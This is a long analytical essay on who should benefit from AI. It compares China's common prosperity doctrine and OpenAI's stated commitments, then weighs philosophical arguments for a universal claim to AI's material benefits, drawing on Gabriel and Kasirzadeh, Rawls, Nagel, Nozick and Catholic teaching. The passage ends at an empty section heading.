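# Common Prosperity and AI: Who Should Benefit, and How Rivals Could Cooperate

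## What common prosperity means and who is competing over AI

Common prosperity means that the gains from economic growth, or from a new technology, reach the whole population. The phrase is also the English name of a roughly seventy-year-old Chinese government doctrine, which the country's leaders now apply to artificial intelligence. In the United States, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has promised since 2018 that its most advanced systems will benefit all of humanity. Both promises address who should get the gains if AI makes the world much richer. But the companies and countries that build AI compete with one another, and a competitor in a hurry may share little of what it earns and take little care over safety.

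The question is larger for AI than for most products because AI may be a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine and the electric motor. Most of the economy uses such a technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) takes this definition from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg and cites research suggesting that AI may soon meet it. A general-purpose technology changes wages, prices and the balance between countries, so it affects even people who never buy it.

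### What society might owe each person

The idea that everyone should benefit from AI could mean any of four things. People could receive material benefits, such as higher incomes, cheaper goods or new medicines. They could have access to AI systems, so that they can use them or build on them. They could have a say in how companies and governments develop and use AI. Or they could be protected from its dangers, whether or not they earn money from it.

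Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the Central Claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, which an opportunity to benefit does not satisfy. They treat a right to a say and the control of risks as separate, though probably valid, matters. Companies speak more loosely. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that companies used "democratisation" for spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits and the decisions about it. Use and development are forms of access, profits are a material benefit, and taking part in decisions is a say.

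People can have one of the four without the others, and sometimes the four conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and a malicious user could use it to find poisons. If only a handful of licensed researchers use the tool but everyone who needs the medicines can get them, the public benefits materially without having access to the tool. People can also have access without the material benefit, as when a freelance translator can use a free chatbot but loses work because her clients use it too. Giving the public a say can also reduce access, since voters may want some systems restricted. Seger and colleagues therefore treat decisions differently from the other three, and argue that the public's interests and values should determine how widely those are spread.

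Access to AI means little to people who lack the internet connection or money they need to use it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite figures showing that two billion people are offline and that one in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day.

### The Chinese doctrine

"Common prosperity", *gongtong fuyu* in Chinese, first appeared in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, on 25 September 1953, in a list of 65 approved slogans for the anniversary of the People's Republic. Bandurski's *Common Prosperity* traces what the party has meant by it since. In 1953 it meant collective farming. Peasants would hold land, livestock and large equipment in common, and so avoid the capitalist road, on which a few get rich and the rest stay destitute. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping kept the goal but reversed the method. From 1979 the party press argued that some peasants should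 get rich first and pull the others along. In December of that year, the *People's Daily* explained that common prosperity "does not mean equal wealth".

Xi Jinping used the phrase "common prosperity" as soon as he became party leader in November 2012, but for years he did little with it. The political scientist Minxin Pei (2021) counted newspaper headlines containing the phrase and found about 19 a year from 2013 to 2020, fewer than half the yearly average under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. Pei found 299 in September 2021 alone. By then the government had made Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, a "demonstration zone" for common prosperity, and Xi had given the speech of 17 August 2021 that remains the fullest statement of the doctrine.

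That speech, published in English the next year as *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (Xi, 2022), described a prosperity "for everyone", material and non-material, and ruled out both prosperity for a minority and "rigid egalitarianism". Xi wanted gaps in income and consumption to narrow gradually by 2025, everyone to have equitable access to basic public services by 2035, and the gaps to be within "an appropriate range" by mid-century. His means included taxes, social insurance, transfer payments, the adjustment of "excessive incomes" and tougher action against monopolies. He was also wary of promising too much, and said the state should concentrate on basic needs and avoid the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism".

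Pei thought the programme had many aims but few policies. The central government's document on Zhejiang contained no property tax, the measure the urban middle class dreaded most, and no account of who would pay for better social services. Zhejiang's own plan had firmer targets, including a ratio of urban to rural incomes below 1.9. Businesses were still nervous, and Han Wenxiu, a senior economic official, felt it necessary to promise that the party would not "kill the rich to help the poor".

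Xi observed in 2021 that new technology was affecting jobs and the distribution of income, in some ways badly. Five years later, AI is a regular part of the official account of common prosperity. *Smart tech, better lives* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes nearly 100,000 people in Zhejiang who have trained in e-commerce and similar work with AI and digital tools. It also states that common prosperity "is not redistribution", which is hard to reconcile with Xi's list of taxes and transfers. The claim also fits poorly with one of the report's own examples, a solar-panel factory where AI has cut the labour cost of inspection to one-eighth of its former level. The saving makes the economy larger, but who prospers from it depends on where the saved wages go, which is a question of distribution.

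Other parts of the Chinese state do plan for distribution. Xinhua's *China to advance common prosperity for all during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) reports that seven of the 20 main indicators in the draft Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 concern employment, income, education, health, care and life expectancy. Li's *China to head off AI-fuelled inequality by lifting salaries, narrowing pay gap* describes a labour ministry blueprint that promotes collective wage bargaining in private firms and better pay for frontline workers, partly to cushion the effects of AI.

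In July 2026, Xi extended the language of common prosperity to other countries. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told a conference in Shanghai that AI should drive "shared prosperity and common security", and welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization. The 2021 doctrine concerned China's 1.4 billion people and set dates for narrowing the gaps between their incomes. Xi's more modest offer to other countries consisted of 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 states.

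### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI published its charter in 2018, when it was still a small research laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defined AGI as systems that act largely on their own and do most paid work better than people can. It promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity, meaning a duty like a trustee's to put humanity's interests before its own.

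The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project with good values if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this commitment because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. Its promise of broad benefit included no sum and no test that outsiders could use to check whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

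In its later statements, OpenAI hopes for wider prosperity but commits itself to less. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), wants everyone to have access to AI and wants democratic processes, as well as AI companies, to settle the key decisions. He hopes for a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", and suggests that governments may need new economic models to achieve it. He does not repeat the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, though he expects periods of collaboration with governments and other developers. As the news site The Decoder pointed out, his fifth principle, adaptability, explicitly reserves the right to change course.

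Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, later proposed a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth and an opportunity for each person to have a "meaningful share" of the prosperity. They also favoured an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that in 2024 OpenAI cut its formal mission statement to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety.

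The non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI held shares worth about $130 billion in October 2025, according to its board chair in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). That makes it one of the richest charities in history. Divided equally among everyone alive, the shares would provide a single payment of about $16 per person.

### Five standards and three incomes

People use at least five standards to judge whether prosperity has become common, and an invented example shows where they disagree. A shareholder, a clerk and a smallholder have yearly incomes of 100, 20 and 2. AI arrives, and one of three outcomes follows, depending on policy.

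| | Shareholder | Clerk | Smallholder | Total | Top income as a multiple of the bottom | Top minus bottom | Shareholder's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 2 | 122 | 50 | 98 | 82% |
| Outcome A | 300 | 22 | 2 | 324 | 150 | 298 | 93% |
| Outcome B | 200 | 30 | 5 | 235 | 40 | 195 | 85% |
| Outcome C | 120 | 40 | 10 | 170 | 12 | 110 | 71% |

The least demanding standard is that nobody loses, and all three outcomes meet it. If nothing else mattered, A would be the natural choice because its total is the largest, even though the shareholder gets 200 of the 202 units of new income and the smallholder gets none. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim is stricter because it requires that the smallholder gain something.

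A second standard is that everyone reaches a decent minimum. On this view, inequality above that minimum is not unjust in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice between sufficiency and equality as one of the main disputes about equality. Whether a case passes depends on where the minimum is set. If a decent life requires 4, both B and C pass. If it requires 8, only C passes, and if it requires 12, all three fail. Xi's emphasis on basic needs fits this standard.

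The American philosopher John Rawls went further, arguing that the worst off should do as well as possible. His difference principle, as reproduced in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, permits inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* contrasts it with strict egalitarianism, which calls for equal shares. The smallholder gets 2 in outcome A, 5 in B and 10 in C, so the principle selects C, or B if C is unattainable. The reference entry *Difference principle* (2015) notes that the principle has the lowest priority among Rawls's principles. Equal basic liberties come first, so Rawls would not accept a government jailing its critics to reach outcome C.

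The fourth standard is that gaps narrow. C again does best, but there are several ways to measure a gap, and they can give different results. In B, the ratio of the shareholder's income to the smallholder's falls from 50 to 40, but the shareholder's part of total income rises from 82 to 85 per cent. The absolute gap between the top and bottom incomes grows in every outcome, including C. A government can therefore do well or badly by this standard depending on the measure it picks, and Zhejiang picked a ratio.

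C satisfies both Rawls's principle and the gap standard, but the two can disagree. Under Rawls's principle, a fourth outcome of 1,000, 40 and 11 is better than C because the smallholder has one unit more, even though the gap is enormous. If a fire halved the shareholder's income and changed nothing else, the gap would narrow but nobody would be better off, so common prosperity can hardly consist only of narrowing gaps.

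Anyone who looks only at growth will choose A, which has the largest total but also the widest gap by every measure in the table. The example is designed to produce this conflict, and real policies may raise both the total and the incomes of the poorest. Even in this example, the conflict can be avoided if the shareholder in A pays the clerk 18 and the smallholder 8. The other two would then have exactly what they would have in C, and he would keep 274, far more than he would have in C. But he would have to choose to pay, or someone would have to make him.

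Suppose he chooses to, but may change his mind next year. The clerk and the smallholder then have good reason to please him. The fifth standard is that nobody should live under another's arbitrary power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Elizabeth Anderson similarly argues that equality is primarily about how people stand towards one another, including whether some command and others must defer, and only secondarily about who has how much. The table can't show whether this standard is met, because incomes of 274, 40 and 10 look the same whether the last two people have a legal right to their payments or receive them as a favour.

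The same point applies to countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to support and speed up international access to the benefits of AI by sharing the resources for building it, access to finished systems, or part of the financial proceeds. They warn that a powerful state could use this sharing to pressure weaker ones into adopting policies against their own interests. They also warn that most nations may come to rely on foreign AI for growth and public services while having little influence over it. A country in that position could meet the first four standards but not the fifth.

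Xi's and OpenAI's promises share a weakness, because both leave key judgments to those who made them. Xi left the Communist Party to decide which incomes are excessive, and one of his stated reasons for pursuing common prosperity was to "solidify the foundations of the Party's long-term governance". OpenAI's charter left OpenAI to judge when a concentration of power is undue. Altman later said that AI companies should not make the key decisions alone, which would be an improvement if OpenAI acts on it.

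### The competitors in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the leading frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable AI models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among publicly available models on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The American companies' main foreign rivals are Chinese, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi. Most of these rivals have a different commercial policy for their models' weights.

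The weights are the numbers, often trillions of them, that a model acquires in training, and whoever holds the file can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Open weights matter for the fifth standard because a user with her own copy does not depend on the developer's goodwill. They also affect protection from risks, because the developer cannot recall a copy or control what people do with it. Even a limited release is hard to enforce. Seger and colleagues recount that when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, the file was on a public download site a week later.

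Raschka measured how far open models trail by finding when a public proprietary model first reached each one's score. In early December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. These figures compare only public models. The leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release, and the true lag would be longer if they did. Not every American model is ahead of every Chinese one. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one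 widely used index.

The American lead is much wider in compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. The United States' share of all AI compute acquired since 2022 is 72 per cent, rising to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and because export controls restrict what it can buy. It has three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres that are running or under construction, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

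The United States has a sevenfold lead in compute but only a three-month lead in models, perhaps partly because following takes less compute than leading. But compute also limits how many customers a developer can serve and how much work its models can do for them, so the American advantage may show up more in earnings than in model quality.

The US and Chinese governments back the companies. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, and Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials want American AI to spread abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. China promotes open models and cooperation with poorer countries, and objects to what Xi calls "overstretching the national security concept". Chinese open-source models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, by the official count in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils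 new cooperation body* (2026). Most other countries have no frontier developer, and if the estimates of compute are right, the rest of the world together holds less than a fifth of it.

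## Whether everyone has a moral claim to benefit

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented the obstetric forceps. Until then, a doctor who faced an obstructed birth could try a caesarean section, which often killed the mother, or break her pubic bone. Forceps could save both mother and child. The Chamberlens kept the design secret for more than three generations because it was good for business, hiding their forceps in medical bags and under surgical drapes. In 1723 a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, demonstrated a similar instrument that he had invented independently, and within ten years forceps were part of normal practice.

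Volvo behaved differently. In 1959 its engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt. Simpler belts had let the body twist and the head hit the inside of the car. Bohlin's design halved the rate of injury and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third. After some discussion, Volvo patented the belt but let every other carmaker use it without paying royalties. It has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

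Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with these two cases. Few people would defend the Chamberlens, but it is harder to say what they did wrong. Perhaps they were ungenerous with something that was theirs, or perhaps they withheld something to which women in labour had a claim. The difference matters for AI because people can insist on a claim but can only hope for generosity. AI is also a harder case in one respect, because every answer from a model uses chips and electricity, whereas forceps and seat belts were cheap to make once someone had seen the design.

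### The Central Claim

In their July 2026 paper, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technologies. They write that these technologies belong to the world, by which they mean that every person is entitled to benefit materially from their invention and use. The word "belong" suggests more than this definition includes, since it doesn't give anyone ownership or a vote.

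"Everyone" includes people who did nothing to build the technology. "Materially" means that a person must actually gain something, not just have the opportunity to, so a free AI tutor for a child whose village has no electricity would not count. The benefit can be indirect, such as care from a clinic that uses AI or a payment out of AI profits.

The claim covers only technologies that are both transformational and beneficial. A transformational technology profoundly affects many parts of life. A beneficial one can be expected to create enormous value, provided people distribute and use it well. Forceps and seat belts may not count as transformational, since each changed only one part of life. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that AI might not either, if it proves disappointing.

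Gabriel and Kasirzadeh place the resulting duties partly on states and partly on "technologists", meaning the people and organisations that decide how to design, fund and run a technology. Gabriel works for one of these organisations, Google DeepMind. He and Kasirzadeh give five arguments and don't regard any as conclusive, but they think the arguments together establish a *pro tanto* claim, meaning one that has real weight but that other considerations could outweigh.

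### Human rights and essential goods

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed it because they thought poor countries could not develop without access to science. René Cassin, the French jurist who helped draft the Declaration, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind. An international covenant of 1966 repeats the right, but governments and scholars have given it much less attention than the rights to free speech and a fair trial.

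Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not rest their case on the treaties. They start from a shorter list of rights, which protect basic needs:

1. Everyone has a right to the goods that a minimally decent life requires, such as food, shelter, health care and education.
2. If a technology is necessary for providing those goods, or is the best feasible way to provide them, people who lack them have a claim to benefit from it.
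3. AI is such a technology, or will become one.

It follows that people whose basic needs are unmet have a claim to benefit from AI.

The weakest point is the premise about AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for most of these purposes, apart from special cases such as forecasting extreme weather, which is why they add "the best feasible way". They point to mobile phones, which helped people in poor countries earn more, learn more and get help in emergencies, without the conditions that donors attach to foreign aid or the decades that institutional reform can take. But AI won't necessarily do the same, and a health ministry with a fixed budget may still save more lives with mosquito nets than with AI.

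One could also object that human rights bind governments, not companies. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when a state fails its citizens, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. On this view, how much an AI company owes depends partly on how badly governments fail their citizens.

Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the standard of sufficiency, because it gives people no further claim once their basic needs are met. This remains true even though the decent minimum can rise, since it depends on what is possible at the time. For example, if AI makes expert diagnosis cheap, the right to health care may come to include it.

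### Doing good at small cost

Act consequentialists believe that everyone must always do whatever has the best overall results. If they are right, the makers of a hugely useful technology must spread its benefits wherever that does the most good. Many philosophers reject act consequentialism because it demands too much of people and allows harm to a few for the sake of many. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use a milder premise, that anyone who can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. They add that developers of advanced technologies are often in this position, and conclude that these developers would be wrong not to share the benefits widely.

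An AI developer might object that its costs are large. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the gain, and the gain to the world could be vast. But suppose a company makes $10 billion a year and could create benefits worth $1 trillion by giving up $9 billion of it. The cost is less than one per cent of the gain, but it is nine-tenths of the company's profit. If that counts as "little", the milder premise demands nearly as much as act consequentialism, and people who rejected act consequentialism as too demanding will reject this premise too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers count the absolute cost, and they say that this view needs more study. They also think it is a mistake to assume that morality can never impose large costs.

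The argument is safest where sharing costs little in absolute terms, as it did for Volvo, which gave up royalties but kept selling cars. Unlike the rights argument, it sets no upper limit on how much should be shared, and it applies to any kind of benefit. But it falls short of the Central Claim in two ways. First, a person may have a duty to do good without anyone in particular having a claim on her. Most people think they should give to charity, but no particular charity is entitled to their money. Second, a developer trying to do as much good as possible might skip people who are expensive to reach, whereas the Central Claim includes everyone.

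### The luck of birthplace

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a high-income country, and neither chose where to be born. The argument from birthplace starts from the luck egalitarian premise that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Its second premise is that people who have been lucky have a responsibility to reduce this unfairness. Because access to general-purpose technologies greatly affects how countries fare, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that those who control such technologies should use them to make people's chances in life more equal.

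Someone might agree that the world is unfair but deny that she owes anything to strangers she has never harmed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have no decisive answer. They say that defenders of the argument may maintain their position, since people give fairness great weight in ordinary life, and that the duty could also have other sources.

They answer more fully the critic who asks why rich countries shouldn't just send money. Technology shapes the opportunities people will have later, so it may do more lasting good than a transfer. Rich countries also aren't sending nearly enough money, which leaves more for others to do.

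The argument has no upper limit as long as chances remain unequal, whatever caused the inequality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe it as global in scope, but it does not give everyone a claim. A person born healthy to a comfortable family in Switzerland has had good luck, so under this argument she has duties but no claim to a share.

### The common stock of knowledge

AI developers depend on the binary logic of Leibniz and Boole, research from publicly funded universities, and text that millions of people wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base two arguments on this dependence.

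One argument is based on past contributions to science. Many generations have kept up science as a shared practice, whose aim, in Francis Bacon's words, was "the relief of man's estate". People who draw on the common stock of knowledge should add to it. AI developers draw on it heavily and make money from it, so they owe a substantial return. Publishing their research may not be enough, because some findings are too dangerous to publish and science also depends on healthy, educated people. Developers should therefore put some of the proceeds back into health and education.

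The other argument, which concerns the present, is that everyone who contributes to a joint product should get a fair return. Nearly everyone contributes to AI, including miners, teachers, taxpayers and the people who maintain power grids. Developers already pay wages and taxes, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these reward all contributors fairly. They conclude that sharing the benefits widely is the best way to make up the difference.

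A subsistence fisher, a small child or the inhabitant of a remote island seems to have contributed nothing to a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can measure individual contributions to something so large, so the practical course is to let everyone benefit. This is good advice for an administrator who can't tell contributors from non-contributors, but it doesn't give a moral claim to a fisher who really contributed nothing.

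The argument about the past supports the fisher's claim better. Boole is dead, so a developer who owes him something can meet that obligation only by benefiting other people. If the purpose of science was to relieve the condition of humanity, the fisher is as suitable a recipient as anyone. But the argument does not establish how much the developer owes, or why a company that sells a useful product at a fair price has not already met its obligation.

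### Unjust institutions, and whether justice stops at the border

The last of the five arguments rests on the injustice of the world economy, not on how AI was made. Its first premise is that principles of distributive justice, which govern how wealth and opportunities are shared, apply wherever institutions bind people together by force and shape their lives without their consent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy does this, since it has trade treaties and sanctions and affects people who never chose to join it. They also argue that its present rules are unjust, because rich countries often shelter their own industries while destabilising those of poorer ones, whoever holds power in a country can sell off its natural resources, and multinational companies seldom answer for harm they do abroad. People who profit from an unjust system and have the power to improve it share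 a duty to do so. AI developers profit from global supply chains and control a powerful tool for improving the system, so they should use AI to benefit the people it has failed.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that only members of the same state owe one another distributive justice, so its principles do not apply to the world economy. A state forces its laws on its citizens and claims them as the laws' joint authors, which entitles them to ask why the laws leave some of them so much poorer than others. No world government exists, so a Malian cannot ask the same of a Swede. Nagel still held that everyone has a humanitarian duty to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights, wherever the victims live.

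The leading AI developers are in the United States and China. If Nagel is right, citizens of those two countries may have a claim of justice to a fair share of the proceeds from AI, while everyone else can ask only for relief from severe hardship. The rights argument would still hold, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote Nagel in support of it, on the "minimal concern we owe to fellow human beings". The arguments from birthplace and from unjust institutions would largely fail.

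Nagel was defending a limit that John Rawls had placed on his own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* says many early readers wanted to apply Rawls's difference principle, which favours the worst off, to the whole world, though Rawls did not. The limit is awkward because if the luck of being born to rich parents gives nobody a right to a larger share, it is unclear why being born in a rich country should.

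Mises Review's *Indifference to the World* (2005), a libertarian review of Nagel's article, argued that Nagel had unintentionally shown that Rawls had no basis for his premise that people don't deserve to gain from talent or social advantage. Global egalitarians instead accept the premise and apply it across borders.

American export controls affect which AI chips a company in a third country can buy. Another uncomfortable result of Nagel's view is that the American government owes that country's people less, partly because it doesn't claim to act in their country's name. One can accept that institutions create duties of justice without going this far. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*, for example, endorses Nagel's political approach to justice but rejects his "strong statism".

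The British political theorist David Miller took a middle position, arguing that some principles of justice are global but weaker than those that hold within a state, partly because self-governing nations should bear some responsibility for the results of their choices. That argument about responsibility is more plausible for a country that squandered its oil money than for one that never had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that they do not need the stronger principles. Some 650 million people are hungry and 150 million children are stunted, so the world economy fails even by weak standards. This is a good reply for people in severe need, but it does little to support the claims of people above the minimum, which is where Nagel and Miller disagree most with the egalitarians.

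### Nozick on gifts and property

The American libertarian Robert Nozick would have objected to such claims. In an example from his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), some people find a public address system, decide to entertain their neighbourhood with it, and post a list assigning each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. One resident has sometimes opened his window to listen, and has enjoyed it. After 138 days, his turn comes. Nozick thought the resident had no obligation to take it, since he never agreed to the scheme and might prefer his free day to a whole year of broadcasts. Similarly, a person who throws books into other people's houses can't demand payment for them.

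Nozick concluded that although everyone benefits from language, institutions and ideas that long-forgotten people created, this does not create "a general floating debt" that society may collect. His conclusion bears directly on the argument from common knowledge.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the resident in Nozick's example benefits passively from his neighbours' broadcasts, whereas AI developers gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and turn it into products. A developer is more like a resident who records all the broadcasts and sells the recordings, and many people would say that he owes his neighbours something. Active use makes a debt more plausible, but it doesn't prove that there is one, because a novelist also makes money from a language she did not invent, and nobody thinks she owes royalties to its speakers.

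Nozick's theory of property poses a broader challenge. According to LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, an open textbook, the theory holds that if people start from a just position and exchange freely, the result is just, however unequal. Nozick applied this to joint products too. Workers, suppliers and investors each reach their own agreements, and once everyone has received the agreed price, nothing is left for society to divide. On this view, the miner and the data-centre electrician already received their share of AI when they were paid.

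Nozick's theory, however, requires that people start from a just position and exchange freely. A government that seized a miner's land violated the first condition, and a developer that copied a writer's book without permission violated the second. Nozick should recognise the miner's and the writer's complaints, but these belong to them and not to humanity at large.

The forceps are a harder test for Nozick's principles, which seem to imply that the Chamberlens wronged nobody, since their secrecy left women no worse off than if the family had invented nothing. People who can't accept this have a reason to doubt the principles. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that property in things is harder to justify than ownership of oneself, because it imposes duties on everyone else. It is not obvious how inventing or enclosing something can oblige all others to keep away from it. This objection is stronger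 against patents, which forbid copying, than against secrets. The Chamberlens did not stop Palfijn from making his own forceps, and a company that keeps its model's weights secret does not forbid anyone to train another model.

Nozick was mainly concerned with what people may be forced to do. In a later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he described several layers of ethics and said society may use coercion only to enforce the most basic one, respect for rights against interference. He could therefore have admired Volvo, and even urged AI companies to follow its example, while opposing a tax that forced them to. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that a person can have a duty of fairness that others would be wrong to enforce. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to about the argument from common knowledge, but a voluntary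 promise to share is worth less to the recipients than a legal right.

### The inventor's reward and what remains in dispute

Inventors also have a case for benefiting from their work. Article 27, which gives everyone a share in the benefits of science, also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors in their scientific work. Bohlin used skill that other engineers lacked. AI companies and their investors take large financial risks, and fewer would do so if they expected no return.

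Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept all this. If contributions create claims, larger contributions may create larger ones, and if bad luck deserves a remedy, effort may deserve a reward. They therefore allow unequal shares, but they reject a moral right to exclusive benefit, which would let an inventor keep everyone else from gaining anything. In practice, the law can easily allow unequal shares without allowing exclusive benefit. A modern patent lasts about 20 years and requires the inventor to publish the design. Under such a law, the Chamberlens could have had a profitable monopoly, and other doctors could still have used forceps several generations earlier than they did.

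Few AI companies claim exclusive benefit. They sell to almost anyone who can pay, and many offer a free version. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow that ordinary markets can satisfy the Central Claim if prices don't keep people out, so a company could endorse the claim, point to its free chatbot and change nothing. The two doubt that markets alone will be enough for AI, because many people lack the infrastructure to use it and companies neglect products for poor customers. But this is a prediction about markets, and an economist could share their moral view and reject the prediction.

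The dispute is mainly over how much people should get. The Central Claim requires that the smallholder in the earlier example end up with more than his original 2. It is much less clear whether 3 would be enough. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that "something significant" is due to everyone in a world like the present one, but they set no figure. The amount depends on people's needs, the size of the gains, past contributions and whether governments do their part, among other things.

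The strength of a person's claim also depends on their circumstances. All five arguments support the smallholder if he is poor and lives in a poor country. A clerk with a comfortable income in a rich country has no unmet basic needs, was fairly lucky in her birthplace and probably gains from the rules of world trade. Her claim rests on the arguments from beneficence and common knowledge, the two that leave most open how much is owed. The case for sharing with the world's poor is therefore much stronger than the case for sharing with everyone, although the Central Claim treats both as entitlements.

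### Common ownership in Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church has an older argument that includes everyone from the start. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV applied it to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his first encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. He presented the letter at a news conference with Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The argument rests on the universal destination of goods, the principle that God gave the earth to the whole human family, so everyone has a right to use its goods. Private property is legitimate as a way of looking after those goods for the common benefit, but it is never "absolute or inviolable" and always ranks below the universal right. Leo XIV extends the principle from soil and water to "patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data". If a few people hold these things without adequate sharing and access, they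 violate the principle.

Extending this moral claim to AI is the step most open to question, because people made the algorithms. Leo XIV's reason for including data, that many contributors produced it, doesn't depend on faith. He also observes that AI consumes energy, water and minerals.

Secular philosophers have also defended common ownership. Thomas Paine held that the earth in its uncultivated state was the common property of all, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use this idea to support the claim of the fisher who contributed nothing else. But if people own copper and land in common, they are entitled to payment for those resources, though not obviously to a share in everything that others make with them. Raw materials may account for only a small part of what an AI company is worth. Believers can justify a larger share because, in Catholic teaching, property of every kind has a social function.

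Leo XIV says those who own and build AI should help give everyone access to it and to the education needed to use it. He wants them to make clear who answers for a system's decisions, and he wants people to be able to challenge those decisions. In his view, data should not be left entirely in private hands. Companies should check their supply chains for forced labour and protect the poorly paid workers who label data and screen disturbing material, and employers who introduce AI should take verifiable steps to protect and retrain their staff. He also thinks giving AI good values is not enough if a few developers choose them, so developers should open their ethical frameworks to public debate.

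Much of this lies outside the Central Claim, which concerns only material benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't mind how people benefit, so a large enough yearly payment to everyone could satisfy them. But Leo XIV would object if the payment replaced work, because he believes people should be able to live with dignity through their own labour, and that financial help can't be the only response to poverty. The Berggruen Institute's *Pope Leo* (2026) presents the encyclical as a case for "universal basic capital", in which everyone owns part of the productive economy. The passages it quotes support taxes and growth that includes the poor from the start, but they don't mention giving everyone capital.

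Leo XIV also calls on the world to "disarm" AI. He means that developers should stop racing to build ever more powerful algorithms for commercial or geopolitical dominance, and stop assuming that technical power brings a right to govern. A company that did this alone might lose its place to a less scrupulous rival. But he also wants binding laws, independent oversight, international cooperation, and political leaders able to slow things down.

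## Whether new technology has spread prosperity or concentrated it

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone will spread the benefits of AI to everyone. Economists have argued since the first cotton mills about whether markets spread the gains from new technology, and the history of earlier machines gives some idea of when the doubt is justified. AI has now been in wide use for about four years, long enough to provide some early evidence.

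### How a machine changes what people earn

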